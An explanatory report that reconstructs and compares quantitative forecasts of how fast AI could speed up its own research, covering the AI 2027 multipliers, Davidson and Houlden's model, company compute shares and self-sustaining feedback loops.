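| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 | 2,000 |

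The medians add up to 118 research-years, four fifths of them in the last step.

The median of 4 combines several guesses about what a superhuman coder would still lack. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that it would lack nothing, because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard for AI. They gave a 25% chance that it would need only new training environments, which humans could build in about two years. In the other 60%, they expected the work to take about five years. Either the company would have too little compute to train the missing skills and would need better algorithms first, or researchers would have to solve a scientific problem, such as how to make AI learn from much less data.

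### Where the multipliers come from

The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder is far below the roughly 100-fold increase in coding speed that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to do next. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the largest gain to come from moving chips between projects. Suppose a company's most important project gets 20% of its compute. Giving that project all the chips today might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, it could go about five times as fast.

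They guessed that this flexibility would speed up research overall by 1.5 to 3 times. Smaller experiments and less waste would each multiply that by 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments by 1.1 to 1.5. After a slight reduction for the copies' shared blind spots, the product was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

For the superhuman AI researcher, they relied mainly on two estimates:

- The first starts from their 21-fold gain for faster and more numerous researchers, and multiplies it by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best. Lack of diversity then cuts the result roughly in half, to 26.
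- The second multiplies the roughly tenfold gain from the March 2024 survey of AI company researchers by the same 2.5, which gives 24.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two estimates agreed so well, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both estimates include the same factor of 2.5, taken from their survey of eight friends on researcher quality. If that factor is wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same proportion.

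They got the multiplier of 250 by multiplying 25 by a tenfold gain from superhuman experiment choice. To reach superintelligence from there, they thought AI would have to improve by about 1.25 times as much as in the previous step. At the same rate, that would make research another 18 times as fast (10<sup>1.25</sup>). They lowered this to eightfold because they expected diminishing returns, which gives 2,000. Both multipliers depend on the 25, so if it should have been 12.5 and the later gains are right, they fall to 125 and 1,000.

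### Converting research-years into calendar time

Suppose the multiplier rises by the same percentage with every research-year of progress, from *m*<sub>0</sub> at the start of a step to *m*<sub>1</sub> at the end. If the step takes *N* research-years, adding up the time for each small part of it gives:

*T* = (*N*/*m*<sub>0</sub>) × (1 − *m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>) / ln(*m*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>)

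The first part, *N*/*m*<sub>0</sub>, is the time the step would take if AI didn't improve. The rest is a multiplier that accounts for improvement during the step. For the step from coder to researcher, the multiplier is (1 − 0.2)/1.61, or about 0.5, which halves the time from 0.8 years (4/5) to 0.40.

| Step | Years at the starting multiplier | Years with a rising multiplier | Median in the published simulation |
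|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.94 | 0.85 | about 1 |

The formula gives a slightly longer time for the first step because it leaves out the 15% chance that the coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. Including that chance lowers the median gap to about 3.4 research-years, which takes 0.34 calendar years.

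Kokotajlo and Lifland say only that they interpolated the multiplier exponentially. If it rose exponentially with calendar time instead of with research-years, the steps would take 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11 years, which fits their published results less well.

The forecast's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder, whereas the times in the formula add up to about 10 months. The two figures differ because each step has a small chance of taking extremely long, which usually makes the median of the total higher than the sum of the medians. The 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

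In each step, the early research takes most of the time. Between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, for example, the first half of the research-years takes 76% of the calendar time. The starting multipliers therefore affect the date more than the larger ones at the end.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Three of them forecast the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, assuming that the former arrived in 2027. Their median was 11.5 research-years, compared with 19 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's own forecast, but they expected the step to take about a year instead of 0.3 years. Their medians imply an average multiplier of about 12, compared with about 64 in the original forecast. The two groups thus disagreed much more about how far AI would speed up research than about how much research remained.

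### Can progress run 2,000 times as fast?

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises the multipliers because they require nearly every part of AI research to speed up. By Amdahl's law, a multiplier of 25 is impossible if more than 4% of the work stays at its old speed. For a multiplier of 2,000, the limit is 0.05%. The author lists tasks that a simple cycle of experiments leaves out, such as collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and testing for safety, and expects some of them to be hard to automate.

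Kokotajlo replied that the forecast already allowed for such bottlenecks. Ryan Greenblatt answered more specifically that the milestones depend on AI's weakest relevant ability, so an AI system that still needed humans for one essential research task would not yet be a superhuman AI researcher. The critic accepted this in *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but added that such demanding milestones may take longer to reach. The objection then applies to the number of research-years instead of the multipliers.

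It also leaves open what a company can do about inputs that AI researchers can't multiply, such as chips, real-world data and human experts' time. One commenter estimated that much better research taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of experiment compute more than 100 times as useful. *When Decades Become Days*, a later essay on the same forecast, describes how AI might reach the scenario's final multiplier of about 2,500. AI could choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that ruin half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the compute. Multiplying these gains gives 2,500, but the interviews with AI company researchers suggested that such savings tend to overlap.

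The highest multipliers affect the date less than one might expect. The following table caps the multiplier at different levels and keeps all the other medians the same.

| Highest multiplier | Time from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 months |
| 250 | 13 months |
| 25 | 5 years |
| 5 | 24 years |

Lowering the limit on the research speed-up from 2,000-fold to 250-fold therefore adds only about three months to the forecast, but a limit near 25-fold would add years. If the substitution formula holds with θ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, extra labour alone can speed up research by at most 32-fold, and the same 118 research-years take about four years. Under that limit, a takeoff within a year would require AI that gets much more out of each experiment.

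### How one guess produces the range around 19 research-years

To estimate the gap between a superhuman and a superintelligent AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered the earlier point at which AI would match the median researcher at a leading company. They estimated that the field would have done about 10 research-years of work by then, measured at the 2025 pace. They guessed that it would take another 5 to reach the superhuman AI researcher, for a total of 15.

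They then assumed that every doubling of the total improves AI's research ability by the same factor. The step from median to superhuman researcher multiplies the total by 1.5. By definition, the next step is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the total has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 to 22.5 and then to 33.75. The additional work is:

15 × 1.5<sup>2</sup> − 15 = 18.75 research-years

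This is the published median of 19. The guess of 5 had an 80% interval from 1 to 25. With 1 instead of 5, the total grows 1.1-fold in the earlier step, and the next gap is 11 × 1.1<sup>2</sup> − 11, or about 2.3 research-years. With 25, the total grows 3.5-fold, and the gap is 35 × 3.5<sup>2</sup> − 35, or about 394. The published interval was 2.3 to 380, so uncertainty in this one guess explains nearly all of the interval's width.

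The same guess affects the last step too. Kokotajlo and Lifland took a central value of 1.5 for the size of that step relative to the previous one, slightly more than the 1.25 they used for the multiplier. With everything else at its central value, the results are:

| Research-years from median to superhuman AI researcher | Gap to superintelligent AI researcher | Calendar time | Further gap to superintelligence | Calendar time |
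|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 research-years | 2 weeks | 4.4 research-years | 3 days |
| 5 | 19 research-years | 3.6 months | 80 research-years | 7 weeks |
| 25 | 394 research-years | 6 years | 18,000 research-years | 30 years |

The middle row gives 80 research-years for the last gap. The published median is 95 and comes from a simulation that varies all the guesses together. The simulation lets the last step be anywhere from 0.3 to 7.5 times as large as the one before, which helps explain an upper limit of a million research-years. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that limit was probably too high.

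The summary table gives an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 calendar years for the step to a superintelligent AI researcher, but the 56 may be a mistake. In this reconstruction, the formula reproduces the lower end but converts the upper end, 380 research-years, to about 6 calendar years. The forecast's late date for that milestone, 2034, also fits 6 years much better.

The other input, the 10 research-years of past work, matters much less. Doubling it to 20 lowers the result from 19 to 14, and halving it to 5 raises the result to 30. The earlier guess of 5 matters so much because the calculation squares the growth it implies, and the last step builds on that squared figure. Nobody can check the guess against data, because no company has yet gone from AI that matches its median researcher to AI that surpasses its best.

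The estimate for the last gap also depends on an assumption about how skills spread from AI research to all other cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed about half a step for this. *When Decades Become Days* points out that some fields rely heavily on feedback from the real world. Waymo's developers, for example, didn't foresee that their driverless cars would honk at each other all night in a shared car park. An AI system that has to master business or biology in a few weeks would have little time to learn from such surprises. Lifland answers that long research projects teach general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, and that AI able to learn from very little data could quickly pick up the rest.

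The critic also thought that forecasts like this one would suffer from the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long complex projects take. Kokotajlo considered this a reasonable criticism. A member of the forecasting team also replied that the team's errors had so far gone the other way. That member's median date for human-level general AI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 over the previous three years.

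### What would a different division of compute change?

The forecast assumes that AI researchers get 5% of the company's compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that with 10 million H100 equivalents, this share would run about 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human researchers working at 30 times their usual speed. Dean projected that experiments would get 35% by the end of 2027. Together, the two uses take 40% of the company's compute, and AI researchers get one eighth of that (*s* = 12.5%).

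Suppose the company divided the same 40% equally, with 20% for each use. It would have four times as much AI labour and 57% as much experiment compute. The forecast's own estimates imply how much each change matters. A 30-fold increase in the number of researchers makes progress three times as fast, which implies an α of ln 3/ln 30, or about 0.32. A tenfold cut in compute leaves 40% of the pace, which implies a ζ of about 0.40. The effect on the pace is therefore:

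4<sup>0.32</sup> × 0.57<sup>0.40</sup> ≈ 1.57 × 0.80 ≈ 1.25

The best division for these exponents gives 18% of compute to AI researchers and 22% to experiments, so an equal division is close to the best. If progress were 1.25 times as fast at every stage, the 10 months from superhuman coder to superintelligence would shrink to about 8. By comparison, raising the guess from 5 research-years to 25 adds more than 35 years.

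The 1.25 is only an illustration, because neither exponent comes from a measurement. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6 for the estimated threefold gain from extra researchers. The equal division would slow progress by about 6% at the low end of that interval and make it 1.66 times as fast at the high end. They also based the gain on a 30-fold increase over a human staff, and a company that already has that many researchers might gain less from quadrupling the number.

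The calculation also assumes that σ is 1. With θ = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and labour already 900 times its human level, the same change would slow progress by about 20%, because experiments would be the scarcer input. Dean held the share for AI researchers at about 6% throughout 2027 for a similar reason. He thought a larger share would leave the company with plenty of labour but too few chips to test its ideas. In his projection, *s* falls from 40% in 2026 to about 15% in late 2027, as the formula for the best share predicts when σ is below 1.

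A larger supply of chips would matter more than how compute is split between AI researchers and experiments. Dean expected the compute for experiments to grow more than fivefold between the first and last quarters of 2027, partly because of new chips and partly because research would get a larger share of compute. With a ζ of 0.40, that growth would nearly double the pace. The takeoff forecast does not include it.

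### Years of research and years of progress

A research-year measures effort, and later research-years achieve less than earlier ones. When the field has done 10 research-years of work, one more adds 10% to the total. By the time there is a superintelligent AI researcher, the total is about 34 and one more adds 3%. At superintelligence, one more adds less than 1%.

As *When Decades Become Days* notes, the multiplier compares progress with what humans could achieve at the same point, when the easy ideas may have run out, so a multiplier of 2,000 doesn't mean 2,000 times today's progress. In the reconstruction, ability depends on proportional growth in the total. By that measure, progress at superintelligence is about 155 times as fast as human progress was at the 10-year mark.

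The unit also stops making sense if AI discovers things that humans never would. The multiplier for such discoveries is infinite, and Kokotajlo and Lifland said they weren't sure how to handle this.

In an August 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden instead measured what research achieves. Their unit is a year of AI progress at the recent pace, about a tenfold increase in effective compute, so three years of progress is a 1,000-fold gain. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to reach OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

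Their model starts when AI can do all AI research, with each human researcher replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments stays constant, and AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency (*A*), so there is no share *s* to choose. In the notation of the growth equation, the central values are α = 0.3, ζ = 0.3 and β = 0.25. Each doubling of *A* then takes about 3% less time than the last (2<sup>β−α</sup> times as long), and returns to research (*r*) are α/β, or 1.2.

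Davidson and Houlden also give software a ceiling. Each doubling of *A* lowers *r* by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops. With their central values, *r* drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, so the loop speeds up slightly at first and then begins to fade. They ran the model many times with values from these ranges:

| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
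|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to labour (α) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement before the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

At least three years of progress happened within one year in 57% of the simulations, and within four months in 41%. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in 18%, and within four months in 12%. Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%, and say readers should trust at most one significant figure.

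### What drives Davidson and Houlden's probabilities?

They assume that software accounted for half of recent progress. With compute fixed, software has to supply the other half too, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as usual, and ten years of progress requires 20 times. An initial speed-up of 8 is therefore enough for three years of progress even if the loop never accelerates. In their distribution, the initial speed-up is above 6 about 60% of the time and above 20 about 17% of the time. These probabilities are almost exactly the same as the published one-year results.

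The feedback loop still matters because it accelerates in some simulations and fades in others. These effects happen to roughly cancel out over a year, but not over four months. At a constant pace, only about 21% of simulations would reach three years of progress in four months, and none would reach ten. The ceiling also rules out ten years of progress in 40% of the simulations, so some of the 18% must come from acceleration.

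The initial speed-up is thus the most important assumption for the 60% result. Davidson and Houlden compared several estimates of it. Two based on surveys about abundant labour gave 10 and 28, and one based on surveys about reduced compute gave 21. A simple calculation gave 15 by multiplying a 2.8-fold gain from having 30 times as many researchers by a 5.5-fold gain from thinking 30 times as fast. They chose a lower median of 8 because earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easiest improvements.

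Their central *r* of 1.2 comes from a series of adjustments to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
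| Returns fall further before AI automates all research | 1.2 |

The final value of *r* is close to the starting one only because upward adjustments of almost threefold nearly cancel downward ones of more than threefold. The reduction from 4 to 3 for fixed experiment compute is much smaller than Ho and Whitfill's division by three. Dividing by three at that step instead, and keeping the later adjustments, would leave *r* well below 1. The problems with data on research inputs and outputs that they describe in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also affect the starting estimate.

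The ceiling is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10<sup>28</sup> calculations, compared with 10<sup>24</sup> for everything a human learns in a lifetime. Matching human learning would therefore be about a 10,000-fold gain, which they widen to between 100-fold and a million-fold. They multiply this by a further 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> for ways in which AI could learn better than the brain. For example, people may not live long enough to make full use of a brain with so many connections, and most of their experience has nothing to do with their profession. The total is far larger than the biggest gain they found on record, which was about 100-fold over three years for training a model as good as GPT-2.

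Davidson and Houlden tested two changes to the model. In one, faster progress also requires shorter training runs, so the company uses some of its software gains to train new models more quickly. This hardly affects the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually before it automates everything. The simulation then starts earlier, with a higher *r* and more room for improvement, and the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32%. They say their overall conclusion still holds, but 32% is nearly twice their main estimate.

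### Comparing the two forecasts

Davidson and Houlden made a rough conversion between research-years and years of progress. They estimated that the superintelligent AI researcher is about six years of progress beyond the start of their model, using Greenblatt's guess about how much a million-fold gain in effective compute would improve ability. Superintelligence might be another four years of progress away. On that basis, the first 23 research-years in the *AI 2027* forecast produce about six years of progress, and the last 95 produce only four.

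The forecast for *AI 2027* therefore amounts to ten years of progress in 13 months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than that. The two forecasts overlap more than one would expect from their headline numbers, but they aren't independent, since both rely on some of the same small surveys to estimate how much AI would speed up research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree with Davidson and Houlden mainly about *r*. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that their central guesses imply an *r* of about 4, because they expected going from 10 to 15 research-years (0.58 of a doubling) to make research about five times as fast (2.3 doublings). Even if that speedup took 25 research-years instead of 5, *r* would be about 1.3, so research would still accelerate at the slow end of their range. Davidson and Houlden's range for *r* goes down to 0.4.

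Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson's method undercounts new abilities. Researchers usually measure software progress downwards, by how much less compute today's methods need to match an old system. Measuring it upwards, by how much more compute the old methods would need to match a new system, could give a far larger number. Similarly, Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles *r* to allow for gains in ability, but Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt that this is enough. Upward measurements are hard to make, though, because nobody can train a design from ten years ago with enough compute to find out whether it would ever catch up.

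## What do companies' present compute use and speed-ups show?

Forecasters have had to guess how companies divide their compute and how much AI speeds up their research. They can now partly check those guesses against press reports and the companies' filings and announcements.

### OpenAI's compute in 2024

The most detailed breakdown covers OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports of documents shown to investors, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on running models for users, and $1 billion on research compute after spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which puts the full research cost at $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes research from training, so Epoch AI combined them into a total of about $5 billion for research and development, compared with $1.8 billion for users. The documents date from September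 2024, so the figures for the last months of the year are projections.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, meaning those that directly produced released models. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5's, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges imply a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion, so any total is very uncertain. The central estimate for all the final runs is about $500 million, a tenth of research and development spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

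In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used stock-market filings to estimate that final runs also took a minority of research and development compute spending at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai (12.3%) and MiniMax (22.6%), compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. They had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, but only MiniMax's share fits that expectation.

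These percentages measure money rather than calculations. Chips used for experiments are idle more of the time than chips in a final run, so experiments make up a smaller share of calculations than of spending. Spending is the better measure of the share *s*, because idle chips still count toward it.

### How the division has changed since

Research and development (R&D) fell from about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, with the other half going to serving users, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents during 2025. If the spending shares also apply to chips, R&D capacity roughly tripled, from about 280,000 to 870,000 H100 equivalents.

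Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. The prospectus for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026, puts its compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year at $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* also reports these figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of these costs, down from at most 44%. After allowing for free users, it estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

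Anthropic says in its S-1 filing that customers want more compute than it has. It could presumably have earned more by selling some of the compute it uses for research, so it seems to expect the research to be worth more than those sales. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing similarly in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), describing AI that improves itself as the company's core business plan. He also reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

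The table compares these figures with Dean's projections for *AI 2027*. It leaves out the 2–4% he expected to go to monitoring AI systems.

| Use of compute | Dean, 2024 | OpenAI, 2024 | Dean, 2026 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Dean, late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and other users | 33% | 26% | 28% | at most 34% | 13% |
| All training, research and internal use | 65% | 74% | 70% | at least 66% | 83% |
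| Training runs | 40% | 7% (released models only) | 40% | unpublished | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | unpublished | 20% | unpublished | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | unpublished | 6% | unpublished | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | unpublished | 4% | unpublished | 6% |

Dean's split between users and everything else fits Anthropic's 2026 figures well, but his breakdown of the internal share looks less accurate. His 40% for training is higher than the 7% for final runs partly because it includes attempts at new models that OpenAI never released. The gap also suggests that his 4% for experiments was too low.

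If experiments already take 20% or 30% of a company's compute, the company has much less to gain from raising their share, and most of the growth in experiment compute that Dean projected for 2027 would have to come from new chips.

### The missing figure

No company appears to publish the share of its compute that runs AI researchers, as Cunningham and colleagues also noted. Anthropic's filing describes compute as a single shared resource, and the estimate of 66% doesn't separate Claude's research work from training and experiments.

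OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new family of models, comes closest to showing how a company divides its research compute between AI researchers and experiments. It reports that the share used for internal coding inference (running models that write code for OpenAI's own staff) grew 100-fold in six months. It doesn't give the share itself, but since no share can exceed 100%, the starting figure was at most 1%. If the share was 6% at the end of the six months, it was 0.06% at the start.

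Dean's projection for 2025 works out to about 4% of all training, research and internal compute. OpenAI therefore probably entered 2026 using less compute for AI researchers than he projected. Since then, it may have passed his projection or may still be far below it.

OpenAI also says that its internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew only about 22-fold over the same six months. It doesn't explain the difference. Research coding may have been a small part of agent use at first, newer models may need more compute per token, or OpenAI may have started counting the same work under its research budget. In the last case, the 100-fold figure would overstate the real growth.

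The formula for the best share predicts rapid growth from a very low level when AI systems start to compete with human staff. The growth doesn't show where the share will level off, or whether it will later fall because experiments become the bottleneck.

### Code written, tasks led by AI and the pace of research

An Anthropic report from June 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, says that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure is self-reported, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful code. Even if all research labour had become eight times as productive, research input would rise only 1.9-fold in the running example (α = 0.3) with experiment compute held fixed.

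**Tasks led by AI.** The same Anthropic report compares Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models released in 2025. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several improvements to the efficiency of running models. Neither result measures the share of a company's whole research programme that AI can lead.

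OpenAI also built its own tests from real research tasks, such as debugging, speeding up low-level code and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on the combined index, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. But on a test based on NanoGPT, a small language model, Sol scored 9.7% and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 14.5%. A single test may therefore be a poor guide to how useful a model is for research.

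**Pace of research.** Most of the evidence is people's estimates of their own productivity. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's safety and capability report on that model, staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 estimated 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They also point to a 2025 METR trial in which AI slowed experienced software developers.

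None of these numbers measures how much faster a company's models improve because of AI. OpenAI warns that its figures on compute and tokens don't by themselves measure research progress.

### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this by calculating the strength of the feedback loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. The strength of the loop is the product of three terms, and has to exceed 1:

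- **Returns to research.** Software efficiency (*A*) and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. The inputs include both staff and chips, so in this report's notation the term is (α + ζ)/β rather than α/β.
- **Capability gained from better software.** Multiplying *A* by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, which means that each doubling adds about 4.5.
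- **Research gained from better capability.** This is the proportional increase in research input from one more point on the index. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it.

With the first two values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15% to meet this threshold.

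For comparison, Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes Anthropic's research four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, which is too low. The strength of the loop is then:

6.5 × ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.56

At this strength, each doubling of *A* multiplies research input by about 1.5. With returns of 1, research input would have to double to keep the growth rate steady, so progress would slow unless the company added staff or chips.

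The result depends on what the fourfold figure refers to and when the gain happened. The next table varies both and keeps the other values the same.

| Gain over the 16 points | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Staff are twice as productive, and labour is a third of research input | 0.09 |
| Staff are four times as productive, and labour is a third of research input | 0.19 |
| All research is four times as productive | 0.56 |
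| All research is four times as productive, with the whole gain in the last eight points | 1.13 |
| All research is 12 times as productive | 1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the third row, which is generous because the survey asked about people's work rather than the value of experiments. But an average over 16 points would hide any recent jump. They think the gain per point has been rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

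### How the answer depends on the other values

Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year for training at small scale to tenfold a year for all kinds of software improvement. At tenfold a year, returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so the estimated gain of 9% would exceed it.

However, tenfold yearly growth in software doesn't fit the value of 6.5. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Together with a tenfold gain in software, that should have added about 25 points a year, but Claude took more than a year to gain 16. If better software adds fewer points than assumed, the threshold rises again, to at least 11%. With threefold software growth, the expected gain is about 17 points a year, much closer to Claude's actual gain.

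Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second way to calculate the research gained per point: multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI by their estimated return to researcher quality (0.15 to 0.3). Combined with the 6.5 points, that return means doubling *A* is worth as much as having two to four times as many AI researchers. The lower end matches the growth equation's assumption that AI labour grows in proportion to *A*.

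With returns to research of 1, the loop would then sustain itself only if running AI accounted for more than half of all research spending, even at the upper end. The stricter threshold of 0.21 that Jaffe and Sherburn used would require about 70%. If running AI accounts for one third of spending, the best share in the running example, the loop's strength is only about 0.3 to 0.65.

A company couldn't strengthen the loop just by moving more chips to AI researchers. The calculation uses the spending share only as an indication of how much research depends on AI labour. It also leaves out that better software might reduce the compute needed for each experiment.

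Another assumption is that better software raises capability in the same way as more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because many software improvements depend on the scale of training. Tadepalli's efficiency estimate has the same problem. But companies may have found methods that depend on scale because they were building larger models, and might look for different methods if they couldn't scale up.

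AI may also improve only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, the kind of improvement OpenAI credits to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these gains are tightly limited. If code already uses half of a chip's processing power, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. An acceleration could also be limited to abilities that help with AI research, while other economically useful skills improve more slowly.

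Progress can accelerate even if the software loop can't sustain itself, because companies can spend the revenue from better models on more chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It estimates Anthropic's contracts for future computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic's models improve faster over the next few years, the new chips may explain much of the speed-up.

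### Measurements that would settle the parameters

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues, who proposed 14 ways to track the automation of AI research, think companies could fairly easily record how many researchers they have, how they divide their compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital. Governments could collect the commercially sensitive figures in confidence and publish only industry totals.

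| Observation | What it would help to estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute shares and prices over several years | Relative weights of labour and experiments; σ | Companies may divide compute badly, and AI's share rises anyway as it becomes more capable |
| Random changes to teams' AI labour and experiment compute | α, ζ and σ | Teams share ideas, and a short trial misses slower changes in how they work |
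| Random assignment of older and newer models | Research gained per point of capability | Faster work on a task may not lead to a better final model |
| Compute used per successful experiment | Whether software gains and better taste make experiments cheaper | Some successes disappear at full scale |

Estimating σ from compute shares alone would be slow. If σ is 0.87 and the best share for AI researchers is 20%, a tenfold gain in *A* lowers that share to about 16%. Outsiders could easily mistake such a change for an ordinary budget decision. The shares would still help to estimate the relative size of α and ζ if companies also reported how much labour humans still supply.

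Randomly changing teams' budgets would show larger effects. In the running example, ten times the AI labour would double a team's progress, and ten times the experiment compute would quadruple it. But such a trial measures returns for only one team. If the whole company expanded its AI workforce, different teams might make the same discoveries, which would lower the return to labour.

Comparing models would directly test the weakest number in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Suppose a company randomly gives some researchers a model that is five points better than the one the others use. If each point speeds up research by 15%, their research should go about twice as fast as the others', and at 9% per point, about 1.5 times as fast. A moderately large trial might tell these apart, as long as it measured finished research results instead of lines of code.

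Progress per experiment bears most directly on whether a loop with fixed hardware speeds up or fades. A company could measure it by recording how much compute each experiment used and whether its result still held in the final model. It would have to include failed experiments. It would also have to compare projects of similar difficulty, because otherwise a shift towards easier questions would look like a fall in the compute needed per experiment.
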